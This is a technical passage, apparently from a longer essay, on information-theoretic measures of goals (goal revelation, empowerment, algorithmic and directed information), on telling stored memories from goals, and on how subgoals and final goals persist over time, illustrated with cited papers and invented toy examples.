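A more general treatment of goal ensembles comes from work on how much power people keep when machines assist them. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, study a person who pursues one of N possible goals alongside a robot that doesn't know which. They define goal revelation as the mutual information between the goal G and the whole trajectory ξ, given the starting state s:

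I(G; ξ | s) = H(G | s) − H(G | ξ, s)

The goal stays fixed during the run, and its probabilities represent either an observer's ignorance or the frequencies in a population of runs. Revelation is zero if the person would behave the same way whatever the goal. Revelation is a property of the ensemble, not of any single run. It can reach its maximum even if every run is completely predictable given its goal, because the trajectory identifies the person's goal.

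Goal revelation also limits the plateau. If two distant windows are independent once the goal is known, they share at most as much information as either carries about the goal, which is at most what the whole trajectory carries about it. When each window is a single position of the two-site agent, these three amounts are 0.32 bits, 0.53 bits and almost 1 bit.

The main theorem places goal revelation in a chain of inequalities:

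floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information from actions to trajectory ≤ empowerment

Attainment means the probability that the person would reach a goal if they pursued it. Suppose the goals are equally likely, no trajectory satisfies two of them, and c is the average probability of success. An observer can guess the goal by seeing which one the trajectory satisfies, and will be right at least a fraction c of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard result that connects errors in guessing to remaining uncertainty, then gives the floor:

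log₂ N − h(1 − c) − (1 − c) log₂ (N − 1)

Here h(x) is the entropy of an event that happens with probability x. The formula gives the floor when c is above 1/N, the success rate of blind guessing. Otherwise the floor is zero. With two goals and 90% success, the floor is 0.53 bits. If the two-site agent counts as succeeding when it is at its preferred site at some chosen moment, its position at that moment reveals exactly this much about its goal.

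Goals often overlap in practice, as when one dinner pleases both a client and a colleague. For such cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another floor from two rates. Let p be the rate at which runs satisfy the goal the person was pursuing, and q the average number of goals that a run satisfies, divided by N. Goal revelation is then at least

p log₂ (p/q) + (1 − p) log₂ [(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

With ten equally likely goals, an 80% success rate and an average of two satisfied goals per run, the bound is 1.2 bits out of a possible 3.3. Researchers could estimate the success rate and the average from records of real behaviour if those records included each run's intended goal. The bound can also be positive when people always fail, because runs that satisfy only unintended goals still rule some goals out.

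The upper bounds start from the fact that a goal can affect the world only through what the agent does. The ordinary data-processing inequality doesn't apply here, because people react to what they see, so their actions can carry information about states they didn't cause. Suppose the states are pure noise and a person's only action is to announce whether the current state matches their goal, which is one of two possibilities. The states alone reveal nothing about the goal, but anyone who also hears the announcement can work it out. Directed information avoids this problem. It measures how much the actions so far help predict each new state, beyond what the earlier states already predict, and adds these amounts over the run.

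The directed information equals goal revelation plus a term for randomness in the actions that the goal does not explain, such as exploration or wavering. If the agent follows a deterministic policy for each goal, that term is zero, and all the directed information is information about the goal. If the agent also has only one possible goal, the directed information is zero, even if its actions determine everything that happens around it. A fixed goal is therefore a problem for measures of influence as well as measures of persistence.

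Empowerment avoids the problem because it doesn't refer to actual goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to future states. It is the most information that any pattern of behaviour could transmit, including patterns no purposeful agent would adopt. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has three steps to enter a chosen room out of four. A robot can either make seven irrelevant switches work while blocking the rooms, or open the rooms while disabling the switches. With working switches, the person has eight distinguishable moves at each step (seven flips, or waiting), which gives 8³ = 512 trajectories and 9 bits of empowerment. Goal revelation is zero, and the person can't reach any room. With open rooms, the person can enter any of the four at any of the three steps or wait throughout, which gives only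 13 trajectories and 3.7 bits of empowerment. But the person always reaches the chosen room, and the trajectory reveals all 2 bits of the goal.

### Why some goals stay hidden

Even when goals vary, the trajectory may not reveal them. There are two reasons for this, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call aliasing and ambiguity. Aliasing occurs when different goals produce the same behaviour, as with the planner who secretly hopes to impress a neighbour but does nothing differently. Ambiguity occurs when different behaviours produce trajectories that an observer can't tell apart with certainty. To separate the two, group together all the goals that lead to the same policy in every situation that could arise, and let Z be the group that contains the actual goal. Then

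H(G | ξ, s) = H(G | Z, s) + H(Z | ξ, s)

where the first term on the right is aliasing and the second is ambiguity. A single position of the two-site agent leaves 0.47 bits of ambiguity and no aliasing, because the two goals lead to different policies.

Goal revelation cannot exceed the entropy of Z. A hundred equally likely goals have 6.6 bits of entropy, but if they lead to only two behaviours, watching the agent reveals at most 1 bit. Reaching that limit requires the goals to divide evenly between the two behaviours. If 99 of them lead to one behaviour and the last leads to the other, the limit is 0.08 bits, the same as when 99% of runs have a single goal. Having many possible goals therefore helps only if they lead to different behaviours about equally often.

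Aliasing makes it hard to tell which description of a goal the evidence supports. If "be at site A" and "be at the warmer site" lead to the same behaviour in every run, observing those runs cannot distinguish them. An experimenter would have to add runs in which site B is warmer.

### The same information with and without success

Behaviour can also reveal a goal that the agent never achieves. In another of the paper's examples, a person has two equally likely goals and achieves the chosen one 90% of the time. The other 10% of runs end in a failure that looks the same for both goals. An observer can therefore identify the goal in 90% of runs and learns nothing about it in the rest, so revelation is 0.9 bits. Now suppose that pursuing either goal produces the outcome of the other. The person never succeeds, but the outcome identifies the goal as reliably as before, so revelation is still 0.9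 bits. The lower bound that attainment sets on revelation, however, drops from 0.53 bits to zero.

The plateau has the same limitation. A two-site agent that always mistook A for B would spend 90% of its time at the wrong site, yet its positions far apart in time would still share 0.32 bits. Persistent information about a goal shows that the goal has a lasting effect on behaviour, but an observer must compare outcomes with the goal to find out whether the agent achieves it.

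Both of these examples are artificial, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also tested the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 starting states each. In each state, a person wanted one of five outcomes and took whichever of eight actions was most likely to produce it. The probabilities linking actions to outcomes were drawn at random. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. Five equally likely goals have 2.32 bits of entropy, so most of the information about the goal stayed hidden. Of this hidden information, ambiguity accounted for 1.687 bits and aliasing for only 0.138, although in a third of the states at least two goals shared the same best action.

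The measures ranked the states similarly, with rank correlations (Kendall's τ) between 0.58 and 0.75. Empowerment and goal revelation had the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%. Choosing at random among 50 states would produce agreement only 2% of the time, although the paper compares these results to a coin flip. Agreement fell as the number of goals and actions grew. The set-up also favoured agreement, as the paper notes, because every outcome was a possible goal and nobody had swapped the wires. Each run lasted a single step, so the simulation can't show how information about a goal decays over time.

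### Can a single trajectory do without an ensemble?

One might object that this account makes goals depend too much on things that never happened. Someone who spends forty years building one cathedral surely leaves related traces in the early and late years, whatever other people might have built. Andrei Kolmogorov had a similar concern about information in general. Grünwald and Vitányi report that he thought probabilities suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams but didn't see how to apply them to the information in a novel.

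His alternative was to measure the length of descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and then stops. The choice of programming language changes it by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. The algorithmic mutual information of two strings is the length saved by describing them together, up to another constant:

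I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

No probabilities appear in this definition, so it applies to the early and late parts of a single trajectory.

*Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008) illustrates the advantage of algorithmic mutual information with two coins of different biases and a long fixed string c of zeros and ones. Each digit of c determines which coin to toss at that position. Many passes through the whole string produce a record x, and many more produce a record y. Because c never varies, x and y are statistically independent, and their ordinary mutual information is zero. But anyone who has x can work out c from the frequency of heads at each position, and then needs a shorter program to describe y. The two records therefore share about K(c) bits of algorithmic information. If c encodes the plan of a cathedral, and x and y are noisy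 records of the work in different decades, the fixed plan counts as shared information.

Dębowski shows that such information can keep growing as a text gets longer. In one of his examples, each symbol states a randomly chosen fact from an endless list of yes-or-no facts, and facts further down the list come up less often. If the whole list is set at random before the text begins, the two halves of the text share more ordinary information as the text grows. If the list is fixed but incompressible, all the symbols are independent, so the halves share no ordinary information. In both cases, the number of facts a reader can recover grows as a power of the text's length. For stationary texts with a finite alphabet, Dębowski proves that the algorithmic information between the halves grows with at least as high a power of the text's length as the number of recoverable facts does.

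The two kinds of information are closely related. If P is the probability distribution over pairs of strings, and K(P) is the length of the shortest program that computes it, then, up to a constant,

I(X; Y) − K(P) ≤ average of I(x : y) ≤ I(X; Y) + 2K(P)

When a complicated goal is fixed, its description is part of P, which is why the algorithmic measure can be large while the ordinary one is zero. Grünwald and Vitányi also prove that if the programs are given P, the average algorithmic information equals the ordinary kind to within a constant. So the algorithmic measure is large for the cathedral only relative to someone who hasn't yet seen the plan. In a sense, this measure also has its own ensemble, because description lengths correspond to a distribution that gives each string x a weight of 2^(−K(x)), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. This general preference for simplicity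 replaces the choice of goal probabilities.

This approach barely detects simple goals. Janzing and Schölkopf imagine two people who each write down the same 1,000 binary digits. The match would suggest that they communicated if the digits weren't those of π. A short program prints those digits, so the strings share little algorithmic information despite being identical. "Stay at site A" is also short, and its single bit can't be distinguished from the unspecified constants, however faithfully the agent pursues the goal. The algorithmic measure therefore misses goals that are easy to describe, just as the ordinary measure misses goals that never vary.

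The mutual information I(x : y) between two windows also counts every other regularity they share, including the agent's gait and the layout of its surroundings. An ensemble removes whatever is constant across the runs. With a single trajectory, one has to subtract these regularities by supplying a description of them, z, and calculating the conditional information I(x : y | z). The result could still include anything missing from z. The shared information also does not always exist as a separate message that one could call the goal. *Information Distance* (2010) notes that two strings can have a lot of mutual information even when hardly any of it can be extracted from each string separately.

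Even measures that apply to a single case tend to need comparisons with other cases. In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) uses algorithmic information to test whether a regulator, such as a thermostat, contains information about the system it controls. A steady temperature does not show this, because a simple room with a simple device could produce one. Ruffini therefore compares the output with the regulator on and off. Suppose switching it on shortens the description of the output by Δ bits. The upper limit on the probability of any proposed pair of world and regulator then halves for each bit by which their shared information falls short of Δ. (The limit applies to each pair separately, so many improbable pairs could still be probable in total.) The argument works for a single episode, but it requires knowing what would have happened without the regulator. Kosoy's measure of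 goal-directedness, as described in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), also applies to a single policy. It compares the length of the goal's description with that of the simplest policy that serves the goal at least as well as the policy being measured.

Finally, nobody can calculate algorithmic information exactly, because no program can compute K(x) for every x. We can run all possible programs in parallel and record the shortest one that has printed x so far, but a shorter program may still be running, and we have no general way to tell whether it will ever stop. The search therefore gives an upper limit on K(x) that may fall at any time. File compressors also give upper limits, and Ruffini recommends using the same compressor for every condition in a comparison. Estimating mutual information, however, means subtracting one upper limit from the sum of two others,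 so the result can be too high or too low. For example, if the cathedral's builder kept an encrypted diary, the diary and the building might both contain the entire plan, but a compressor that couldn't break the cipher would compress them as if they were unrelated.

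## How can a stored memory be told from a goal?

A diary might match a cathedral because the builder consults it every morning before laying stone, or because the builder writes up the day's work in it every evening. The diary guides the construction in the first case and only records it in the second. Yet in both cases it could share the same number of bits with the finished walls, even for centuries.

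Mutual information can't distinguish a stored memory from a goal because it is symmetric, meaning that I(X; Y) equals I(Y; X). When shared information decays slowly, something must persist, but the decay curve doesn't show whether an agent's internal state records the past or steers the future. If the curve for a squirrel's behaviour plateaus, the cause could be what the squirrel wants or what it remembers about where the nuts are.

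To tell a stored memory from a goal, one first has to separate the agent's internal state from its environment. The forum post *How to Disentangle the Past and the Future* uses one variable for the agent's memory and another for the state of the world outside it. An LED has practically no memory, because whether it shines depends only on the present voltage. For such a system, the past is informative about the future only through the state of the outside world. For an agent with memory, the past and the future become independent only once you know both the state of the world and the memory. The post gives the example of a presentation on a laptop. Someone who remembers copying the file can predict that it will be there at the meeting, and so can someone who doesn't remember but turns on the laptop and looks.

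Memories and goals are both part of the internal state, so this separation alone doesn't distinguish them. We also have to ask what depends on what.

### Devices that hold one bit

In an invented example, a visitor calls out "on" or "off" at random every morning, and a lamp is either on or off every evening. At noon, a device holds one bit. Any copy of a random bit made with a 5% chance of error shares 1 − h(0.05) = 0.71 bits with the original, where h(x) is again the entropy of an event with probability x.

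A logger copies the morning call into a stored bit with a 5% error rate, while someone else sets the lamp by tossing a coin. The logger's bit shares 0.71 bits of information with the call and none with the lamp. A controller ignores the call, stores a random target as its bit and sets the lamp to match, also with a 5% error rate. Its bit shares no information with the call and 0.71 bits with the lamp. An observer who has kept records can easily tell the two devices apart by checking whether the bit helps predict the lamp when the call is already known.

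This test fails for an instruction follower, which stores the call without error and then sets the lamp accordingly, failing 5% of the time. It steers the lamp as well as the controller does, but anyone who heard the call already knows what it has stored, so its bit adds nothing to their predictions. Now suppose a bystander device stores the call perfectly and does nothing else, while a caretaker who also heard the call sets the lamp with a 5% error. The call, the bit and the lamp then agree exactly as often as they do with the instruction follower, so no analysis of the records can distinguish the two devices.

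An experimenter can tell them apart by intervening. At noon, the experimenter tosses a coin, writes the result into the device and changes nothing else. The instruction follower's lamp now follows the coin, while the bystander's lamp still follows the call. The table gives the shared information in bits.

| Device | Shared with the call | Shared with the lamp | Added about the lamp once the call is known | Shared with the lamp when a coin sets the bit |
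|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logger | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Controller | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Instruction follower | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Bystander | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |

Mistakes in storage can partly replace the experimenter's coin. If the instruction follower mishears 5% of the calls, the lamp follows the misheard version, and the follower's stored bit now gives someone who knows the call an extra 0.17 bits of information about the lamp. But this evidence depends on the accuracy of the observer's own record. If the bystander and the caretaker both hear every call correctly and the observer mishears 5% of them, the bystander's stored bit also adds 0.17 bits about the lamp, only because it is a better record of the call than the observer's.

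### Splitting the dependence by direction

Directed information extends this kind of test to long sequences in which influence can run both ways. Let E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ be successive states of the environment and M₁, M₂, …, Mₙ the agent's internal states, with each Eᵢ just before Mᵢ. The directed information from the environment to the internal state is

I(E → M) = Σ I(E₁…Eᵢ ; Mᵢ | M₁…Mᵢ₋₁)

Each term, as before, counts only information that earlier internal states had not already revealed. *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* credits this definition to a paper that James Massey published in 1990. In the other direction, the sum starts at i = 2 because the environment comes first:

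I(M → E) = Σ I(M₁…Mᵢ₋₁ ; Eᵢ | E₁…Eᵢ₋₁)

Massey and Massey (2005), in *Conservation of mutual and directed information*, gave a conservation law that connects these sums to ordinary mutual information:

I(E₁…Eₙ ; M₁…Mₙ) = I(E → M) + I(M → E)

It holds because, when the variables are added one at a time in the order they occur, each increases the total shared information by exactly one term. That term belongs to the first sum if the variable is an internal state and to the second if it is a state of the environment, so the two sums together count every dependence exactly once.

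For the devices, E₁ is the call, E₂ is the lamp and the stored bit stays the same throughout. All 0.71 bits run from environment to device in the logger and from device to environment in the controller. An instruction follower that mishears 5% of calls has 0.71 bits running inwards and 0.17 running outwards. If it hears perfectly, it has 1 bit running inwards and none outwards, although it still controls the lamp. The law correctly divides a statistical dependence here, but the division doesn't match what causes what.

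*Quantifying causal influences* (2012) describes a closely related failure of transfer entropy, which measures how much one sequence's past helps predict another's next value once the other's own past is known. In a toy model, two sequences copy each other perfectly at every step. Each value returns to its original sequence two steps later, so each sequence's own past predicts it completely. Transfer entropy is therefore zero in both directions, even though each sequence completely determines the other's next value. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) explains that measuring a causal effect requires perturbing its source. It describes a measure by Ay and Polani that replaces observed probabilities with those that result when someone sets the source's value from outside, as the experimenter's coin does.

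These measures can also attribute a joint effect to one variable. *Information Flows?* (2015) argues that transfer entropy assigns influences to a single source when they have no single location. For example, suppose a device's bit means "flip the switch" or "leave it alone", and the lamp starts on or off at random. Neither the bit nor the starting state alone reveals anything about the lamp's final state, but together they determine it. An observer who knows the starting state gains one full bit of information about the final state from the stored bit, exactly as if it meant "on" or "off". But only the device that stores "on" or "off" brings the lamp to the same state regardless of how it started, the robustness that earlier sections associated with goals. Detecting this difference requires setting the bit by coin toss and comparing it with the lamp's final state, without taking the starting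 state into account. The flipping device's bit then shares no information with the final state.

Directed information doesn't measure how long a goal lasts either, because it counts only information that earlier steps didn't provide. Suppose the controller keeps one randomly chosen target for a year and sets the lamp every evening, with a 5% chance of error each time. The first evening contributes 0.71 bits of outward directed information and the second 0.17, and the total for the year can't exceed 1 bit. Yet the settings on any two evenings share 0.55 bits, however far apart they are. This plateau in shared information shows that something persists, and directed information helps show the direction of its influence, so a study of goals needs both measures.

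### Plasticity and empowerment

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) apply directed information to the whole exchange between an agent and its environment. They define plasticity as the directed information from the agent's observations to its actions, or the highest such value if they are considering several environments. Empowerment, the capacity to influence later observations, uses the same measure from actions to observations. An agent's plasticity therefore equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. When Alice and Bob play poker, the influence of Alice's bets on Bob's is both her empowerment and his plasticity.

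The conservation law also produces a trade-off between an agent's plasticity and its empowerment. Abel and colleagues prove that when both are measured over the same interval, they add up to no more than a limit that depends on the interval's length and the number of possible observations and actions. They illustrate this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, a random process controls the light and the lever does nothing, so the mouse learns the most and controls nothing. At the other end, the lever fully controls the light, so the mouse learns nothing from a light it has set itself. The limit does not apply when plasticity and empowerment are measured over different intervals, so an instruction follower can be plastic in the morning and have control in the evening.

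For an instruction follower that hears perfectly, the directed information from its actions to the lamp is zero, because the call already predicts both the actions and the lamp. Empowerment is still 0.71 bits, because it is a maximum over possible behaviour and an agent in the same position could act at random. Taking the maximum is rather like an intervention, and it captures potential rather than actual influence. Empowerment therefore measures how much control the switch offers to whoever operates it, and would be the same for a device that left the switch alone.

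Plasticity doesn't measure memory, because an agent can react to what it sees and immediately forget it. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) derives a method for finding behaviour that maximises a step-by-step version of plasticity. In one test, an agent on a grid could enter a room where every action moved it to a random place, or one where it could move predictably. It went to the random room, where there was always something new to react to. In a smaller environment with two states and two actions, the method settled on behaviour with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment.

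Measuring a memory requires a gap between what the agent observes and what it does. Abel and colleagues allow for this by generalising directed information to use an observation window and an action window that can begin and end at different times. However, their measure takes account of everything the agent did before the action window. If an agent acts on an instruction perfectly every day, its actions on the first day already reveal the instruction, so those on the hundredth day add nothing to the measure. A logger that never acts has no plasticity. For such cases, Abel and colleagues suggest replacing the actions with the agent's internal states, which would give the logger its 0.71 bits.

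### Why memories concern the past

None of this explains why internal states record the past and steer the future when the basic laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time. In *Information dynamics and the arrow of time*, Ebtekar (2021) considers two systems, A and B, that evolve separately except for one interaction, in which A's state at time 1 influences B's state at time 2. One can describe B as a memory that records A, or A as an actor that changes B. Both descriptions fit the same causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects.

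Two variables in such a graph can share information only if one influences the other or something earlier influenced both. Suppose A changes too quickly to keep any trace of its previous states. B's later states can then share information only with A's state at the moment of contact, so B's memories concern the past. For the same reason, someone who controls A at the moment of contact can change only B's later states, so A's actions concern the future. The instruction follower is B when it hears the call and A when it sets the lamp.

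The second law of thermodynamics, that the entropy of a closed system doesn't fall, is the usual explanation for the direction of time. Ebtekar shows that it isn't enough here. The joint entropy of two systems is

H(A, B) = H(A) + H(B) − I(A; B)

The second law alone doesn't rule out a diary that comes to match events it has had no contact with, because two isolated systems could gain shared information as long as their separate entropies rose by at least as much. The data-processing inequality does rule this out, because it implies that shared information can rise only through interaction. However, it relies on a causal graph whose arrows point forwards in time. Ebtekar derives such a graph for a class of model universes made of simple cells. These universes start from a special initial condition and follow deterministic, reversible laws, but to an observer who sees them only coarsely, they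 behave like random processes in which causes precede effects.

Mlodinow and Brun (2013), in *On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time*, give an earlier argument based on what a memory must be able to do. They imagine a sealed vessel with two chambers, one holding many more gas particles than the other. A rotor in the gap between them turns one notch whenever a particle passes, and turns back when one returns. Anyone who knows the rotor's starting position can work out from its current position how many particles have crossed so far, but anyone who knows its final position can work out how many have yet to cross, so the rotor seems to be a memory of the future too.

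Mlodinow and Brun exclude memory of the future by requiring that a memory be able to record more than one history. If someone slightly disturbs the particles at the start, the gas still spreads out and the rotor still counts the crossings correctly. But if the disturbance comes at the end and we trace the motion backwards, the particles no longer gather on one side in the past, because almost any arrangement of particles becomes more even in both directions of time. Only an exactly right final arrangement gives a history with a normal arrow of time, so as a memory of the future the rotor could record only one history. The same requirement excludes a meter programmed in advance to display the correct count without any contact with the particles, because a tiny change in the gas would make its display wrong.

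The requirement resembles the need for goals to vary before anyone can measure them. The argument has gaps as a proof, though. Ebtekar points out that it doesn't apply to a gas that is already evenly spread, and that it doesn't explain how anyone comes to know the rotor's starting position. A random disturbance at the start would make entropy rise towards both the past and the future, which contradicts what we know of the universe's history. Ebtekar's forward-pointing graph seems a firmer basis, although it too depends on a special starting condition.

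In *Agency in Physics*, Rovelli (2020) models agency by swapping the roles of agent and world in a model of memory. A memory is a trace that the world leaves on an agent, and an action is a trace that an agent leaves on the world. In the model, the agent is a warm system that occasionally touches a cooler one, the world, which has N parts at equal energy. Each contact usually passes some heat to one of the parts, which stays warmer than the rest for a while. This selects one of N possible futures, which produces log₂ N bits of information. Rovelli argues that this information has to come from somewhere, so it must be less than the entropy the contact generates. There could be no choice if the agent and the world had the same temperature.

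The model explains why actions leave traces in the future, but its agent has no goal. Chance determines which part receives the heat, nothing in the agent specifies a target, and the difference soon fades. In Rovelli's broad sense, even a meteorite that hits the Moon is an agent. Rovelli also discusses choices that follow from rules or values, such as a computer's choice of a chess move. If a large-scale description of the computer already determines the move, the choice produces no new information and no entropy. Like the perfect instruction follower, the computer controls what happens next without adding anything unpredictable. Ebtekar objects to Rovelli's treatment of free choice as randomness and describes free choice as planning, in which an algorithm simulates the results of several options and carries out the preferred one, whether or not its own workings are random.

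### Is agency time travel?

Plans seem to reverse this order, since the party in June explains the phone calls in March. In *Saving Time* (2021), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI safety, Scott Garrabrant gives the short definition "agency is time travel". On this view, an agent is a mechanism by which the future affects the past, because it predicts the consequences of its actions and chooses them for those consequences.

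Taken literally, the slogan is wrong. The planner makes the same calls in March whether the party in June is sunny or ruined by a storm, because the calls are affected by the planner's expectation of June and not by the real June. Garrabrant similarly resolves the apparent loop into an ordinary chain of causes, in which an abstract model of the consequences comes before the choice, and the choice comes before the physical consequences. The slogan does describe what an observer sees when an agent is reliable. The lamp in the evening shares 0.71 bits with the controller's bit at noon, and someone who sees only the lamp can infer what the controller was aiming for, but the influence ran from noon to evening.

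MIRI leaves open the harder problem of how an abstract version of something could come before the detailed version in the causal order, as Garrabrant wants. In Judea Pearl's causal graphs, on which the idea draws, an abstract variable that can be calculated from a detailed one comes after it, so the idea of a party that exists in outline in March and in full in June doesn't fit. To tell goals from memories, it is enough to treat the planner's model in March and the party in June as separate variables, which can match well or badly.

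In a related picture, an ideal agent reasons from effects to causes both when it perceives and when it plans. When it perceives, it starts from what it sees and works back to the probable causes. When it plans, it starts from the outcome it wants and works back through possible causes until it reaches an action it can take. Methods for one might therefore be useful for the other. But this similarity in calculation obscures the difference at issue here, which is whether the agent can bring about the event it is reasoning about. Someone who works back from a party they want to hold can make it happen, but a detective who works back from a broken window can't change whether there was a burglary.

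### Which side gives way

Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. The standard example comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round the shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the shopper has made a mistake, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list. Likewise, a belief is supposed to fit the world, and the world is supposed to fit a desire.

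Anscombe's contrast is about what counts as a mistake, which measuring information cannot reveal. In 1987, the philosopher Michael Smith proposed a version based on how the states behave. A belief tends to disappear when perception contradicts it, whereas a desire tends to survive and dispose the person to change the world. This suggests creating a mismatch between the internal state and the environment and watching which of them changes. A logger that can detect the call again will correct its bit, and a controller that can detect the lamp's state will switch it back. The test only works with agents that keep checking, because an instruction follower that sets the lamp and shuts down would not correct a later mismatch.

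A thermostat contains both kinds of state. If someone opens a window while the dial is set to 20 °C, the sensor's reading falls to match the room, but the dial stays at 20 and the heating warms the room until it matches the dial again. The dial also records the temperature someone last chose, so its position is both a memory and a goal, like the instruction follower's bit.

The thermostat also shows a weakness in the coin experiment. If someone turns the dial up from 20 to 22 degrees, the room settles at 22. If someone instead makes the sensor read 2 degrees too high, the heating cuts out early and the room settles at 18. Both interventions change the room's temperature by 2 degrees, so the room could carry as much information about one as about the other. Beliefs guide action too, so intervening on a belief changes the future just as intervening on a goal does. But the room moves towards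 the new dial setting and away from the false reading. Mutual information doesn't capture this difference, just as it doesn't distinguish success from reliable failure. So after finding that an internal state influences the future, an experimenter still has to check what the environment comes to match.

Whether a map resembles a memory or a goal depends on which part of the environment one compares it with. If someone changes the position of a hut on a hiker's map, the hiker walks to the wrong place, but the hut stays where it is. Making the same change to an architect's drawing of an unbuilt hut changes where the hut will be built. A survey and a plan can be identical on paper. They differ in whether people correct the drawing to match the hut or build the hut to match the drawing. One sheet can contain both a record and a plan, as when a hiker pencils a route onto a map.

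Plans nearly always combine memories and goals. The party planner's diary records a decision made in March and directs what happens in June, so one entry is both a memory and a goal. Any goal that lasts must be stored somewhere, whether in a brain, a diary or other people's expectations, so finding that a state is a memory does not show that it isn't a goal. The plan also contains beliefs, such as that the caterer is free on the day. If the caterer cancels, the planner gives up that belief, keeps the date and looks for another caterer. An observer can tell the plan's beliefs from its aim by what the planner changes and what the planner keeps, but only as far as events test them.

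The effect of changing a stored plan also depends on when the change is made and how many copies of the plan exist. If someone secretly changes the date in the planner's diary before the invitations go out, the party moves, but a later change misleads only the planner, and the guests still arrive on the original day. If the planner always checks three calendars and goes with the majority, altering any one of them has no effect, even though the three together determine the date. An experimenter who changed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them held the goal.

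## How long do subgoals and final goals persist?

A subgoal is an intermediate aim that an agent pursues for part of the time it holds a longer-lasting goal. The date in the planner's diary stays the same for months, but booking a caterer takes a week, each phone call takes a few minutes, and dialling takes seconds. Each goal or subgoal is a piece of information that lasts for its own length of time, so the information shared by two moments of the agent's behaviour falls in stages as the time between them grows.

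Animal behaviour has similar layers. *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* (Mazzucato, 2022) describes mice whose sniffs and limb movements last tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The mice combine these movements into sequences of several seconds, such as moving around an object while sniffing it, and repeat the sequences during activities like foraging, which can last minutes or hours. Models with simple Markov dynamics describe the first few seconds of behaviour well but fail over longer periods.

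### Subgoals that start and end

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, agents learn from rewards. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides long tasks into shorter ones. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gave a formal model of a course of action that takes time, called an option. An option consists of a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. For example, the option "open the door" can start only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops when the door is open. When one option ends, the agent chooses another. Options can also select other options, so there can be any number of layers.

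Their main example is a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, where a third of moves go in the wrong direction. Each room has two options, one leading to each of its hallways. When the goal was in a hallway, two rounds of calculation with these options produced the best plan from every cell. With single moves, each round extended the plan by only one cell. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options could bring the agent close to it but not all the way, so the agent also needed single moves.

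When an agent follows options, its visible situation alone does not determine the odds of its next move. Someone with a hand near a cup may be picking it up or putting it down, and only their earlier movements show which. As long as the option runs, the past therefore provides information about the future that the visible situation does not. If an option stops with probability 0.02 at every step, it lasts 50 steps on average, and this extra information fades over about the same time.

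An option can also end early. Sutton and colleagues prove that an agent does not lower its expected return if it drops an option whenever switching has a higher expected value than continuing. How long a subgoal lasts therefore depends on circumstances as well as the plan. For example, the planner stops phoning caterers once a friend offers to cook.

Sutton and colleagues also show how an agent can learn an option from a subgoal. They gave the target hallway a value of 1 and everywhere else outside the room a value of 0. An agent that moved at random learned the values of all eight hallway options. They chose the hallways themselves and leave open where subgoals come from.

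### Three layers in one signal

An invented example shows how layers affect the decay of information. Suppose an observer records one number at each step, such as the agent's distance from home, and this number is the sum of three independent parts. Each part varies randomly with a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and after τ steps its correlation with its earlier value is e^(−τ/T), where T is its lifetime. The final goal produces a part with a lifetime of 1,000 steps and 20% of the variance. The current subgoal's part lasts 50 steps and has 30%, and the details of movement last 2 steps and have 50%. The correlation between two observations is then

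ρ(τ) = 0.2 e^(−τ/1000) + 0.3 e^(−τ/50) + 0.5 e^(−τ/2)

and for Gaussian variables the mutual information follows from the correlation:

I(τ) = −½ log₂ (1 − ρ(τ)²)

| Lag (steps) | Correlation from the final goal | Correlation from the subgoal | Correlation from the details | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.11 | practically 0 | 0.07 |
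| 200 | 0.16 | 0.005 | practically 0 | 0.02 |
| 2,000 | 0.03 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.0005 |

By lag 10 the details no longer contribute to the correlation, and by lag 200 the final goal accounts for 97% of what remains. After that, the mutual information falls by a factor of e about every 500 steps. This is half the final goal's lifetime because, when correlations are weak, mutual information is roughly proportional to their square.

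In the earlier example of a thousand flipping details and one goal, the total information was the sum of what each bit contributed. Here the layers' information can't be added up this way, because the observer sees only the sum of the three parts. At lag 10, nearly half of ρ² comes from multiplying the final goal's correlation by the subgoal's, and this product can't be assigned to either layer alone. The correlation is therefore easier to divide between layers than the information is.

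The table also shows that behaviour can reveal little about a goal the agent still holds. If the observer could measure the final goal's part directly, its values 200 steps apart would share 0.80 bits. The recorded numbers share only 0.02 bits, because the other two parts act as noise. Longer windows help too. Averages over two 100-step windows that start 300 steps apart share 0.12 bits, whereas two single observations 300 steps apart share 0.016 bits.

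### When subgoals depend on the final goal

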